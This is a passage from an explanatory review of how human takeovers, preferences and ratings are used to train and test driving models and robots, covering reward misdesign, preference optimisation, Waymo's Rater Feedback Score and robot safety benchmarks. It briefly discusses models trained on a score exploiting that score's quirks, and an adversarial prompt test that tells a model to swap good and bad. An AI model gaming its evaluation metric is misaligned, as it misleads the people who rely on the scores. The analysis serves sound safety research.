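"Expert takeover data" in a research paper can come from a program instead of a person. In Liu, Gao and colleagues' *TakeAD* (2025) and Gao, Liu and colleagues' *Learning from Mistakes* (2026), which presents a method called TakeVLA, the expert is PDM-Lite, a rule-based program that reads the exact position of every road user from the CARLA simulator. Liu and colleagues say they used a program because open takeover data were lacking. In *TakeAD*, the program takes over for two seconds when it predicts a collision or when its steering differs from the driving model's by more than a set amount. The model is then trained to imitate the program and, through a form of preference optimisation, to prefer the program's action to its own.

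A program never looks away from the road or takes over out of impatience, so these experiments don't include the human errors that Ren and colleagues tried to correct. They therefore can't show how well the methods would handle such errors.

TakeVLA, developed with Xiaomi's electric-vehicle division, also uses the second before each takeover. The program hasn't taken over yet, so there is no driving to copy. But before planning its path, the model writes a short statement of what it should do, and training can correct that statement. If the program is about to brake to avoid a collision, the label for the preceding second is an instruction to stop now. These earlier labels raised the average time-to-collision from 7.53 to 7.99 seconds, a larger gain than the takeover data alone had brought (from 7.23 to 7.56). In one example at a construction site, the original model changed lanes without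 a large enough gap and crashed, while the retrained one waited.

The average covers every road user that the car was approaching within 100 metres, and most such encounters are harmless, so a higher average does not mean that the closest calls became less close. Gao and colleagues also found that the model drove best when 20% of the training samples came from around takeovers. It drove worst when all of them did, presumably because it lost its ability to handle ordinary traffic.

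Fang, Cui and colleagues (2025) used a real person in *CoReVLA*, though still in a simulator. They let the model drive until it crashed or got stuck, then replayed the scene to a safety driver in a virtual-reality headset, who could take over. In one case, the car ahead changed lanes and revealed a broken-down vehicle. The model treated the lane change as extra room and kept its speed until it was too late to avoid a crash, whereas the driver watched the stopped vehicle. After training on the driver's correction, the model changed lanes early and avoided the crash. A driver replaying a known failure probably expects trouble, and so may take over sooner than an owner driving home.

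World Engine finds a driving model's failures without using takeovers. A program runs the model's plans against recorded traffic and flags every scene in which the car would crash or leave the road. World Engine then rebuilds those scenes in a simulator, varies the traffic and improves the model by reinforcement learning. People supply the recorded driving and write the reward, which covers collisions, comfort and progress.

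| Study | Who takes over | Simulated test | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (TakeAD) | A program | 220 routes | 25.4% | 40.8% |
| Gao and colleagues (TakeVLA) | A program | The same 220 routes | 64.8% | 73.7% |
| Fang and colleagues (CoReVLA) | A person in a simulator | A smaller set, Dev10 | 20% | 50% |
| *World Engine* | Nobody | 288 four-second scenes | 73.7% | 88.9% |
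| Ren and colleagues | Drivers and testers on real roads | 587 rebuilt scenes | 70.9% | 81.6% |

The methods were tested differently, so the results in the table can't be used to rank them. CoReVLA's improvement looks the most impressive, but if Dev10 has ten routes, as its name suggests, the improvement amounts to only three more successful routes. Fang and colleagues also report a driving score eight points higher than that of the best earlier system, but most of the earlier systems were not tested on Dev10.

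World Engine is the only one of the five with a road test. It retrained a Huawei model that had already learned from more than 80,000 hours of driving. In simulation, retraining cut collisions by 45.5% in rare cut-in scenes, and cut collisions with pedestrians and cyclists by 15.8% in other rare scenes. On about 200 kilometres of road in Shanghai, the retrained model needed no interventions and the base model needed one, when it tried to accelerate as a neighbouring car merged in front of it. The paper takes this as a sign that the improvement carries over to real vehicles, but if both models averaged one intervention per 200 kilometres, the retrained one would still have had a 37% chance of needing none.

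Human takeovers can reveal problems that an automated search for failures misses. World Engine's search flags only collisions and departures from the road, but a driver may also take over because the car is about to miss its turn or is frightening a worker it would not have hit. The paper acknowledges that its hand-written reward may not capture all the nuances of human driving preferences.

It is also unclear whether a car can keep improving from one batch of failures to the next. TakeAD stopped improving after four rounds, and TakeVLA's average time-to-collision levelled off after the first. Repeated rounds of World Engine tended to destabilise the small model used on the public benchmark. According to the survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), developers still mostly use feedback as a fixed dataset for a single stage of training.

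### What carmakers publish

Some of the most detailed accounts of learning from takeovers come from research papers that companies write with universities, but even these leave out figures that an outsider would want. Ren and colleagues don't report how far the cars drove to produce the 11,162 segments, so readers can't calculate how often drivers took over. They also don't report how many of the takeovers were unnecessary. They write that carmakers could send such updates to production cars over the air, but they don't say whether Changan has done so.

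Tesla publishes collision rates for FSD (Supervised), its driver-assistance system, alongside rates for manually driven Teslas and an estimated average for US roads. These rates can't show what the system learned from drivers' interventions. Electrek, a trade publication, has reported that Tesla tracks the miles between disengagements but had not shared the data, although Tesla claimed 4.5 billion miles of driving with the system. Electrek instead used a dataset compiled by owners, which covered 40,000 miles on the software version then current.

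Even a full count of disengagements would not show whether training on takeover logs improves a car's driving. To find out, a maker would have to train one model with the logs and another without them, drive both on the same roads, and publish the results. Researchers outside the companies do have more data to work with than Liu and colleagues had in 2025. Wang and Zhou's clips include road video, the driver's inputs and the state of the assistance system, and they outnumber those in Ren and colleagues' set.

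## Can human preferences define safe behaviour?

Anyone who writes a reward by hand, as World Engine's researchers did, has to decide how many points to deduct for a crash compared with a late arrival. Researchers have often chosen these numbers badly, which is one reason to learn the reward from human judgments instead.

### Why written rewards go wrong

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and devised eight checks for flaws in a reward. One check compares two outcomes that anybody could rank. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other it stays parked. The team could calculate both totals for nine published rewards, and seven of them gave the drive that ended in a crash a higher total than staying parked.

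The mistake is easy to make. Suppose a reward gives 1 point for each percent of the route and takes away 20 for a crash. Crashing halfway earns 50 − 20 = 30 points, and staying parked earns 0. A penalty of 60 would put the two drives in the right order, at −10 and 0, but the reward would still tolerate far too many crashes. To find out how many, Knox and colleagues calculate the success rate *p* at which driving earns exactly as much on average as staying parked:

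G(parked) = *p* × G(success) + (1 − *p*) × G(crash)

G is the total reward for a drive. In the example, its expected value is zero when 100*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 0, which gives *p* = 1/11. A car that completes one drive for every ten crashes therefore breaks even, which means a crash every six kilometres on a ten-kilometre route. The penalty would have to be ten million points for the break-even point to be one crash per million kilometres.

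Even the strictest of the nine published rewards scored driving above staying parked at a crash rate 2,000 times the team's estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American. One of the nine was for a racing game, where safe driving hardly matters.

If the penalty for crashing is huge, a policy that still crashes often will learn not to move at all. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a reasonably good policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it as the driving improves.

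Many designers also reward habits instead of outcomes. One published reward function penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving over for a pedestrian behaving unpredictably. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that checking by hand for every such side effect is impractical in a task as complex as driving.

Eight teams told Knox and colleagues how they had set their reward, and all eight had adjusted it by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. Human judgments of the driving therefore shaped these rewards, but nobody recorded the judgments. Preference learning collects such judgments and trains on them directly.

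### Learning a reward from comparisons

Most people would struggle to give a manoeuvre a consistent number of points, but they can often say which of two they prefer. Developers collect such choices between pairs of clips, A and B, and fit the reward model R so that

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

If A scores 5 and B scores 3, the gap is 2 and the predicted chance that a rater picks A is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88%. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. Training again uses the −ln P penalty, which in the first case is 0.13 if the rater picked A and 2.13 if the rater picked B. An unexpected choice therefore changes the scores much more than an expected one.

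Only the difference between two scores enters the formula, so a high score does not mean that a manoeuvre is acceptable. It may just be the better of two bad ones. The size of the difference reflects how consistently people choose, not how much harm is at stake. Nearly every rater will prefer an uneventful drive both to one that scrapes a mirror and to one that kills somebody, so those comparisons would not lead the model to score the death thousands of times lower than the scrape. Comparisons can therefore correct a reward that ranks a crash above a parked car, but they don't readily show how much crash risk a completed trip is worth. For that, raters would have to compare gambles, such as arriving a minute earlier with a one-in-a-million chance of a crash.

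Knox and colleagues add that nobody can fully verify a learned reward without already knowing the right one. They recommend running the same checks on a learned reward as on a written one.

### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses comparisons to adjust the policy itself:

1. Developers start with a policy trained by imitation and keep a frozen copy of it.
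2. For each pair of trajectories, they calculate how much more likely the current policy is than the frozen copy to produce each one.
3. They adjust the policy to raise this ratio for the preferred trajectory relative to the rejected one.

*Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* gives the penalty as −ln σ(β[ln(π(A)/π₀(A)) − ln(π(B)/π₀(B))]). A is the preferred trajectory, B is the rejected one, π is the current policy, π₀ is the frozen copy of the policy from before this training, σ(*x*) is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and β sets the strength of the update. Suppose training raises the probability of A from 0.2 to 0.3 and lowers that of B from 0.4 to 0.2. The ratios are then 1.5 and 0.5, so with β = 1 the expression inside σ is ln 3 and σ is 0.75. The penalty falls from 0.69 to 0.29.

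The penalty would be just as low if the probability of A fell to 0.15 and the probability of B fell to 0.10. The policy would then mostly choose trajectories that nobody had judged. One remedy is to add an ordinary imitation penalty that keeps A likely, as a driving system called CSN does.

Sometimes developers have no pair of trajectories to compare, for instance when a passenger complains about a single manoeuvre. Kahneman–Tversky Optimization needs only a "good" or "bad" label for each trajectory. Training makes good trajectories more likely than they were under the frozen copy and bad ones less likely. It measures each change against the policy's average drift from the copy. Developers can give bad examples more weight than good ones. These labels are easier to collect than comparisons, but a "bad" label doesn't show what the car should have done instead.

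### Whose preferences?

In driving research, a "preference" often comes from a formula. DriveDPO, for example, ranks trajectories by combining their similarity to human driving with rule-based safety scores, because some trajectories look human but are unsafe. No person compares the trajectories, so if the rules omit a hazard, the preferences are likely to omit it too. *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) also derives its good and bad labels from rule-based scores.

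Other studies mix human and machine judgments. *VL-DPO* (2026) first retrained a driving model to imitate the trajectories that people had rated highest, which raised the model's average score from 7.08 to 7.86 on an open-loop measure based on human ratings. A vision-language model supplied the comparisons for the DPO stage. *DriveCritic* (2025) used GPT-5 to label some of its training pairs. TakeAD, described in the previous section, treats takeovers as preferences, but a program performs the takeovers.

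Eight people made all the comparisons in *CHOP*, a study of mobile robots (Seneviratne, An and colleagues, 2026). They compared possible paths drawn on still images from a robot's camera. Each of the 187,920 images had four paths: the one the robot had taken, two rotated copies, and one that usually leaned towards the side an annotator favoured. This gave six pairs per image and 1,127,520 pairs in all. Two people judged each image and agreed 79.3% of the time.

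The team used these judgments to retrain three navigation policies in two ways. One trained the policy to imitate the path that won the most comparisons. The other fitted a reward model and trained the policy to score highly on it without departing far from its original behaviour. On unseen comparisons, the reward model matched the human choice 83% of the time.

Seneviratne and colleagues then tested the policies on a real four-legged robot in three places: an open room with an approaching pedestrian, a glass-walled corridor, and a narrow passage between desks where two pedestrians walked towards the robot. They ran each policy five times in each place. The table shows the total results for all three policies.

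| Training | Runs that reached the goal | Collisions and safety interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the recorded paths | 9 of 45 | 43 |
| Imitating the preferred paths | 22 of 45 | 24 |
| Learned reward model | 25 of 45 | About 10 |

This is good evidence that human comparisons can improve a real machine around people, but the gains were uneven. One policy, ViNT, had 14 collisions and interventions when trained on the recorded paths, 15 when trained to imitate the preferred ones, and none when trained with the reward model. These counts also depend on how readily the supervisor stepped in. Even with the best training, the robot failed to reach its goal in 20 of 45 runs, and the study did not measure injuries.

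### What a rater cannot see

The main objection to preference learning is that people like driving that looks smooth or familiar, and a short clip rarely shows the accident that a risky habit eventually causes. Suppose a car passes parked vans closely and at full speed, and raters prefer this to a slower, wider pass 80% of the time. The reward model would score the fast pass ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39 points, higher. If one fast pass in 10,000 hits a child who steps out, and the model scores that crash 10 points lower, the risk lowers the average score by only 0.001 points per pass. The crash would have to score about 14,000 points lower to cancel out the advantage, and ordinary comparisons are very unlikely to produce a gap that large.

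There is some evidence that training on preferences can make driving riskier. *Learning Personalized Driving Styles via Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a planner that originally tended to follow behind vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists. After training towards an aggressive style, it planned to pass them in the opposite lane. The training had worked as intended, since it rewarded aggressive driving. People can also dislike safe driving. Knox and colleagues give the example of a passenger frightened by a driver who brakes late but had seen the hazard all along.

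The robot study's results are more encouraging for visible hazards. Seneviratne and colleagues asked annotators to choose the "safer or more appropriate" path and to consider clearance, collision risk and people nearby, so smoothness was not the main criterion. They then checked the policies' plans against lidar measurements that neither the policies nor the reward model had used. In this open-loop test, the reward model reduced the number of plans that passed within a robot's width of an obstacle by 33% to 66%, depending on the policy.

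Annotators who see only a still image cannot judge the risk from someone hidden behind a pillar. The team also dropped every comparison that an annotator had marked "both bad", which removed warnings that none of the robot's four options was good.

### Setting limits

Developers can rule out dangerous actions first and use human preferences to choose among the rest, so they don't have to let a reward model trade a child's safety for a smooth ride. Suppose a car at the cones has three plans. Passing half a metre from the worker scores 5, passing at 1.5 metres scores 4, and waiting scores 1. A minimum clearance of one metre rules out the first plan however high its score, so the car takes the second.

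*A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors* (Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues, 2023) lists three ways to enforce a limit. If a policy chooses 8 metres a second where the limit is 3, the software can remove all speeds above 3 from the policy's options, substitute a fixed safe action such as braking, or lower the chosen speed to 3, the nearest permitted value. All three work only if the car detects the worker. A limit that is too strict can leave the car stuck at the cones.

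Engineers can write down a maximum speed, but other limits have to be learned from people's behaviour. The Blocker, which Saunders and colleagues trained on human vetoes, learned such a limit. Corrections can also reveal limits. If a robot arm carries a full cup over a laptop and a person pushes it onto a longer route, the person probably regards the space above the laptop as forbidden. But the push could also mean that the person wants the cup kept away from all electronics, or just dislikes that corner of the table. Gu and colleagues warn that people may also give the wrong safety signal, by accident or on purpose.

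Rules for safe behaviour can also be written out in words. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested sets of written rules, which they call constitutions. They used a model to generate rules from pictures of risky scenes, such as one with a chainsaw added to a table. The model then looked for situations in which a rule would give a bad result and amended the rule to cover them. The team's benchmark, ASIMOV, tests whether a model can tell if an instruction is undesirable in a given scene by comparing its answers with 1,140 human labels. Some questions come from hospital injury reports.

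The next table shows how often Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model since superseded, agreed with people. In the adversarial test, the prompt told the model to swap good and bad but still obey any rules.

| Rules | Normal test | Adversarial test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The last rule set had the best average, 84.3%, but at about 300,000 characters it was too long for most people to review. Luck may explain part of its lead, since the team compared 339 sets on the same benchmark. In normal use, the rules added only four points. On the injury questions, the model agreed with people about 90% of the time without rules and 94.7% of the time with the best set.

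Written rules still need interpretation. In a live demonstration, the model flagged cutting a banana as a violation of a rule protecting fragile items. It also flagged cutting an egg, which it classed as a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues note that people disagree about the egg.

Results from a follow-up, ASIMOV-2.0, suggest that models recognise danger more easily than they respect a robot's physical limits (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025, *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*). Five people judged each scenario. Three leading models of September 2025 identified the most likely injury from a written description 92.3% of the time on average. Two of them scored 27 and 40 points lower on video. When asked to point to objects that a robot could handle within stated limits, such as a maximum weight, models broke the limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases. The researchers discarded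 scenarios on which the raters disagreed too much, so the scores don't cover the cases where human judgment is least certain.

More recent tests go beyond single questions. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that yes-or-no judgments and rule-following do not adequately test whether a model understands hazards, and includes 540 tasks that assess safety over longer sequences. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's ASIMOV-Agentic in July. This test measures whether a model refuses unsafe commands and asks a person for help when uncertain.

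Google DeepMind already combines learned judgment with conventional limits. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a model that reasons about safety before acting, while lower-level systems handle functions such as collision avoidance. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that a humanoid robot using this newer model stopped when a person came near and resumed once the area was clear.

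These examples show that the combination is practical, but not how many injuries it prevents. Seneviratne and colleagues ran the four-legged robot without separate collision avoidance, so a good first step would be to repeat their trials with it and measure how many of the remaining collisions a simple limit could stop. For now, the model card for Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) forbids its use in safety-critical work, including transportation.

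## How do people score driving and robot behaviour in tests?

Human ratings and comparisons can also serve as the test. Driving researchers turned to them because their usual open-loop test, which measures the distance between a plan and a recorded path, gives misleading scores when a scene has more than one good response.

### When several responses are acceptable

The standard measure, average displacement error, is the mean distance between the planned and recorded positions over the next few seconds. Suppose a mattress lies in the road, and the recorded driver passed two metres to the left of it. A plan that passes two metres to the right may be just as safe, but at the mattress it is four metres from the recorded path. A plan that drives straight into the mattress is two metres from the recorded path at that point, so it gets a better score.

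A model can even get a low error without camera images. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which simply extending the car's past motion performed well on nuScenes, a popular dataset. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that distance measures alone give limited evidence of safe driving.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared the two kinds of test across eight driving models. Path error had a correlation of −0.36 with the driving score in closed-loop simulation, where −1 would mean that lower error always went with better driving. With so few models, a correlation that weak could easily be chance. PDMS, a rule-based score that checks each plan for things such as collisions and progress, had a correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop driving score.

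Xu and colleagues at Waymo argue that such rules work poorly in rare situations. To check a plan for collisions, the software needs the position and future movement of everything nearby, but a flock of birds can't be marked neatly with a box. The rules also penalise a car heavily for leaving the road, even if it does so to avoid a crash. Waymo instead uses trained people to judge which responses are acceptable.

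### How Waymo finds and rates rare scenes

WOD-E2E is a public dataset of 4,021 driving segments, each 20 seconds long. A model receives images from eight cameras, the car's motion over the previous four seconds and an instruction to go left, right or straight on. It has to plan the next five seconds. The recordings mix manual and autonomous driving, so the path the car took is not always one a human drove.

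Software first searches Waymo's driving logs, using hand-written rules and a multimodal language model, and sorts what it finds into 11 categories. The construction category includes uniformed people directing traffic. Others cover cyclists losing control, animals on the road and vehicles that cut in aggressively. In a trial on 6.39 million miles of logs, the search kept 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%. People then reviewed those miles and kept 30% of them, or about 0.03% of the original total.

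The reviewers therefore rejected more than two-thirds of the scenes the software had classed as rare. Without their review, most of the test would have been fairly ordinary driving. However, the review cannot recover rare scenes that the search missed.

Next, a rater watches the whole segment, works out what the right decision was and chooses the critical moment. This is the earliest frame in which the cameras clearly show the event and the car has begun to respond, for example by braking. The rater also writes down the reason for the choice.

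A prediction model then generates up to 64 possible trajectories from that moment. Software groups them by speed, acceleration and lane changes, and usually sends fewer than 12 to the rater. The rater picks three. At least one must be a good response, and the others should be different kinds of behaviour, possibly worse ones. A viewing tool shows each trajectory against the map, the camera images and the recorded movements of everyone else on the road.

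Each of the three trajectories starts with 10 points. The rater deducts 2 points for a fault in safety (such as a collision or near miss), legality or reaction time, and 1 point for unnecessary braking or inefficient progress. The deductions add up, and the rater can deduct more when several faults occur together. At the cones, a trajectory that sets off illegally before the worker waves and nearly hits someone loses 4 points and scores 6. One that brakes too hard scores 9.

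### The Rater Feedback Score

A model's plan will rarely match any of the three rated trajectories exactly, so Waymo needed a rule for plans that come close. The Rater Feedback Score compares positions at two instants, three and five seconds after the critical moment. For each rated trajectory, the plan earns

*s* × 0.1^max(*m* − 1, 0)

Here *s* is the human rating, and *m* is the larger of two ratios. The first is the plan's distance from the rated trajectory along the direction of travel, divided by the limit for that direction. The second is the same ratio for the sideways distance. The plan gets the full rating if *m* is 1 or less, and the score falls quickly as *m* rises above 1.

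The basic limits are 4 metres lengthwise and 1 metre sideways at three seconds, and 7.2 and 1.8 metres at five seconds. They apply in full when the car is travelling at 11 metres a second or faster, and are halved below 1.4 metres a second. At a speed *v* in between, they are multiplied by 0.5 + 0.5 × (*v* − 1.4)/9.6.

Suppose a trajectory rated 10 starts at 6.2 metres per second. The multiplier is 0.5 + 0.5 × 4.8/9.6 = 0.75, so the lengthwise limit at three seconds is 3.0 metres. If a plan is 3.3 metres ahead of the trajectory at that point, and within the sideways limit, its *m* is 1.1 and it scores 10 × 0.1^0.1, or 7.94. If the plan is back within the limits at five seconds, it scores 10, and the average is 8.97.

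At each instant, the formula uses whichever rated trajectory gives the plan the most points. It then averages the scores for the two instants and raises any average below 4 to 4. For its public ranking, Waymo averages the scores over the 11 scene categories.

Xu and colleagues checked whether the score rises with changes that engineers expect to improve a driving model. They made three such changes to a simple model and tested it on an internal set of rare scenes. The original model scored 7.14. Training on the WOD-E2E scenes raised the score to 7.22, using images from several cameras raised it to 7.30, and sampling several plans at test time raised it to 7.39. The experiment did not test whether a car with a higher score would have fewer collisions.

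The score is only mildly related to path error. Among 19 systems that other teams submitted, WayNet had one of the lowest path errors but a much lower rater score than most, while HMVLM had a higher path error than many others but one of the best rater scores. Xu and colleagues take this to confirm that the new score is needed. But this disagreement alone does not show which measure is right, and the mattress problem is a better argument for the ratings.

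### What a good score can hide

Under the written deductions, a trajectory that hits somebody but has no other fault scores 8, the same as one that brakes unnecessarily and makes slow progress. Xu and colleagues describe 6 as the minimum for a safe and feasible trajectory, so the trajectory that hits somebody would pass by two points. In practice, a trajectory that ends in a crash probably also involves a late reaction or a broken traffic law, and raters can then take off extra points. But how much lower a fatal mistake scores than an irritating one is largely up to each rater.

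The tolerance around each trajectory causes another problem, because it is the same whether or not someone is standing there. Suppose a trajectory rated 10 starts at 6.2 metres a second and stops two metres short of the worker. A second plan that brakes slightly later would stop 2.5 metres further on and hit the worker. It would also score 10, because it stays within the limits of 3.0 metres at three seconds and 5.4 metres at five.

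No plan can score below 4, however bad it is. In one of Waymo's examples, a model gets 4 for turning right when every rated trajectory turns left. A cautious model that scored 8 in each of 100 scenes would average 8. A model that scored 8.2 in 97 of those scenes and drove into somebody in the other three, getting 4 each time, would average 8.07 and rank higher.

A safe plan can also get 4 if none of the three rated trajectories resembles it. In another of Waymo's examples, a cyclist approaches from the left and the model loses points for slowing down much more than the top-rated trajectories. That may be fair, since stopping for no reason can be dangerous too. But the formula only measures distance from the rated trajectories, so an overcautious plan can get the same score as a sensible one that the raters never saw.

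The critical moment makes the test easier in one respect, because the car has already begun to respond by then. The four seconds of past motion given to the model may include the first touch of the brakes. A model could use that hint without recognising the hazard, which is often the hardest part.

Finally, the test is open-loop, meaning the car never carries out the plan, so the score can't show whether the car would correct a poor plan half a second later. Xu and colleagues chose this design because simulating the sensors realistically takes too much computing power. The other road users in the rater's viewing tool also follow their recorded paths, even if the car in the proposed trajectory pulls out in front of them.

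### Training a model on the test score

Developers can also use a score to train a model. Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Poutine* with a fairly small vision-language model, which takes images and text and writes its planned path as text. The model first learned by imitation from 83 hours of ordinary driving in Japan and 11 hours of rare scenes from Waymo. After imitation alone, it scored 7.91 on Waymo's hidden test set.

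The team then used reinforcement learning on the 479 scenes whose ratings Waymo had published. For each scene, the model generated eight plans, and training made the ones that scored above the group's average more likely. The team didn't need a separate reward model, because Waymo's formula can score any plan using the three existing ratings. The final model scored 7.99 and came first in Waymo's 2025 challenge.

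The gain of 0.08 points is small, and the average does not show what produced it. Removing a safety fault from one scene in 25 would raise the average by that much, as would removing an unnecessary braking manoeuvre from two scenes in 25 or moving some plans slightly closer to a rated trajectory.

Xu and colleagues note that another system, AutoVLA, used path error as its reward and gained less from reinforcement learning. It scored 7.56. This fits their argument that the reward should match the test, although the two systems also differed in their training data. But the more closely developers train a model on a score, the more likely the model is to exploit the score's quirks, such as the tolerance that doesn't account for the worker. Waymo limits one form of this by keeping the test ratings secret and allowing each team only six submissions every 30 days.

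Scores have risen a little since then. Waymo held no formal competition in 2026 but kept the ranking open, according to its *Challenges* page. Seo and Joa (2026), in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, scored 8.135 on the hidden test, compared with 8.079 for the next-best published system. They took an existing driving model that writes out its reasoning before planning and adjusted how strongly the reasoning influenced the plan.

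The paths that the recorded cars actually drove averaged 8.13 on the validation scenes, barely above the 8.12 that Poutine scored even before its reinforcement learning. The score measures only how one five-second plan compares with three others, so these results don't show that Poutine, a small research model, drives as well as the drivers and cars that Waymo recorded.

### Blind comparisons of robots

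Robot researchers can rate real behaviour because a robot arm can carry out its plan in front of the person judging it. Comparing policies fairly is difficult, though, because one tested in a tidy laboratory will look better than one tested on a cluttered kitchen table in another city.

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) compares robot policies in pairs. An evaluator at one of seven institutions requests two anonymous policies from a central server, then sets up a scene and writes an instruction. The evaluator runs both policies on the same robot, resetting the scene between runs, then gives each a progress score from 0 to 100, says which was better and explains why. Different comparisons can use different scenes, as long as both policies in a comparison start from the same one.

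The team collected 612 comparisons of seven policies and used the preferences to rank them with an extended version of the formula that fits a reward model to human choices, which accounts for some tasks being harder than others. To check the ranking, the evaluators also ran the other five policies on every task, for a total of 4,284 trials, and the team ranked all seven by average progress. The ranking from pairs matched this full ranking better than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks did, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good match. However, the pairs had an advantage because they came from the same scenes and evaluators as the full ranking.

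In 11% of comparisons, the evaluator's preference did not match the progress scores. Often the two policies made equal progress, but one moved more decisively or succeeded at the first attempt. For example, one robot put a cup on the table and returned to its starting position, while the other kept grabbing the cup again. These observations are useful, but evaluators who like swift, confident movement may not be judging safety, and a robot that hesitates when a hand comes near would probably look sluggish to them.

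RoboArena treats safety mainly as a condition for adding a new policy to its pool. To protect the robots from damage, a specially trained evaluator first runs the policy in a few scenes, ready to intervene like a safety driver.

*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, November 2026), a much larger successor, reports 5,699 blind comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, offices, food courts and factories. Up to 30 full-time operators ran the trials over 41 days in September and October. They tested five specialised robot policies and three general AI models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7) without training any of them for the specific tasks.

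The operators recorded which policy they preferred, but the main ranking is based on whether each policy completed the task. It estimates an ability θ for every policy and a difficulty β for every task, and the chance of success is 1/(1 + exp(β − θ)). If θ is 1 and β is 3, the chance is 12%. Unlike a preference, these results also give information about the task, which was probably hard if both robots failed and easy if both succeeded. The operators' difficulty ratings, from 1 to 10, provide a starting estimate of β.

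The general models did about as well as the specialised policies, but no system completed more than 13% of the tasks in any category, such as stacking or folding. On tasks that operators rated 9 or 10 for difficulty, the success rate was 0.4%.

In a separate part of the study, the team trained the specialised policies on 100 demonstrations of each task and ran 25 trials per task. Operators could stop a trial that might damage the robot or nearby objects, and that trial scored zero. They halted one policy after a single drawer trial and another after nine microwave trials, and the remaining trials in each set also scored zero. A robot that never moved would have received the same score, so anyone interested in safety would want the number of stopped trials reported separately.

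### Do raters agree with each other?

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether different sites rank policies in the same order. They repeatedly split the sites into two random halves, ranked the policies separately in each half and counted how many pairs of policies had the same order in both. For two of the robots, the order matched for about 85% of pairs. For a third, a low-cost arm called SO-101, it matched for only 59%, where chance would give 50%. These figures combine differences between operators, tasks and rooms, so they do not measure how often two people watching the same trial would agree on the result.

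Agreement figures for safe driving are hard to find. Xu and colleagues report none for WOD-E2E, although every score in the benchmark depends on the ratings. The nearest result in robotics is the 79.3% agreement on still images in the four-legged robot study. Moving traffic could be easier to judge because the rater sees what happens next, or harder because there is more to consider.

The missing figures on rater agreement would matter less if raters differed only at random. If each scene's score had a random error of about one point, the errors would mostly cancel out over the 1,505 test scenes and shift a model's average by only about 0.03 points. The gap between the two best published systems is 0.056 points, which is small but could still be real. Errors that raters share, however, do not cancel out, no matter how many scenes they rate.

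For example, raters could share a belief about what the car can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes an experiment on such beliefs, in which people compare two legal drives over the same route. In one, the car waits behind a slow vehicle, and in the other it overtakes successfully. Overtaking is the better choice only if the car can reliably get back into its lane, which a single successful clip can't establish. A rater who trusts the car may therefore prefer overtaking, while one who doesn't may prefer waiting, even if both care equally about safety.

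Smoothness may also influence raters. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) found signs, in an exploratory analysis, that people rated partly automated drives as safer when they had less jerk, meaning fewer abrupt changes in acceleration. The paper warns against generalising from its one scenario. If the pattern holds, raters might mark down an emergency stop because of how it feels. Waymo's written criteria should help, because they penalise only unnecessary braking.

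### Do the ratings predict collisions?

The most direct test would be to run several driving models with different rater scores through the same closed-loop scenes and count the collisions. No such study appears to have been published. Waymo has since made a narrower comparison, in which the best trajectory by Rater Feedback Score was also the best by closed-loop measures 82% of the time, against 51% for average displacement error. This is good evidence that ratings are better than displacement error for picking one trajectory from several, but it doesn't show how many fewer collisions a car would have if its average score rose from 7.9 to 8.1.

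Seo and Joa ran both kinds of test on the same driving model, though on different scenes. With the written reasoning at its normal strength, the model scored 8.24 on held-out Waymo scenes and had 13 at-fault collisions in 300 simulated drives. At half strength, it scored 8.21 and had 10 collisions. Both differences could be due to chance, so the results neither support nor undermine the rater score. They do suggest that it would take far more than 300 drives to link gains of a few hundredths of a point to crashes.

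It would also have to count collisions themselves, because an overall closed-loop score can reflect things other than collisions. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, progress along the route was the part of PDMS that best predicted the closed-loop driving score, with a correlation of 0.83. The collision check had a correlation of only 0.45, partly because nearly all the models already scored close to the maximum on it. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) found that the comfort score in Bench2Drive, the closed-loop benchmark used in the first study, depends mostly on details of the software and on how the evaluators divide a drive into segments.

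## How well do safety drivers protect people during road tests?

Testing a car on a public road puts people in danger, so developers rely on a safety driver to catch the mistakes that earlier tests missed. A driver who is watching the road can often prevent a crash, but people are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails. The takeover figures that companies publish are a poor guide to how often safety drivers miss something.

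### The job

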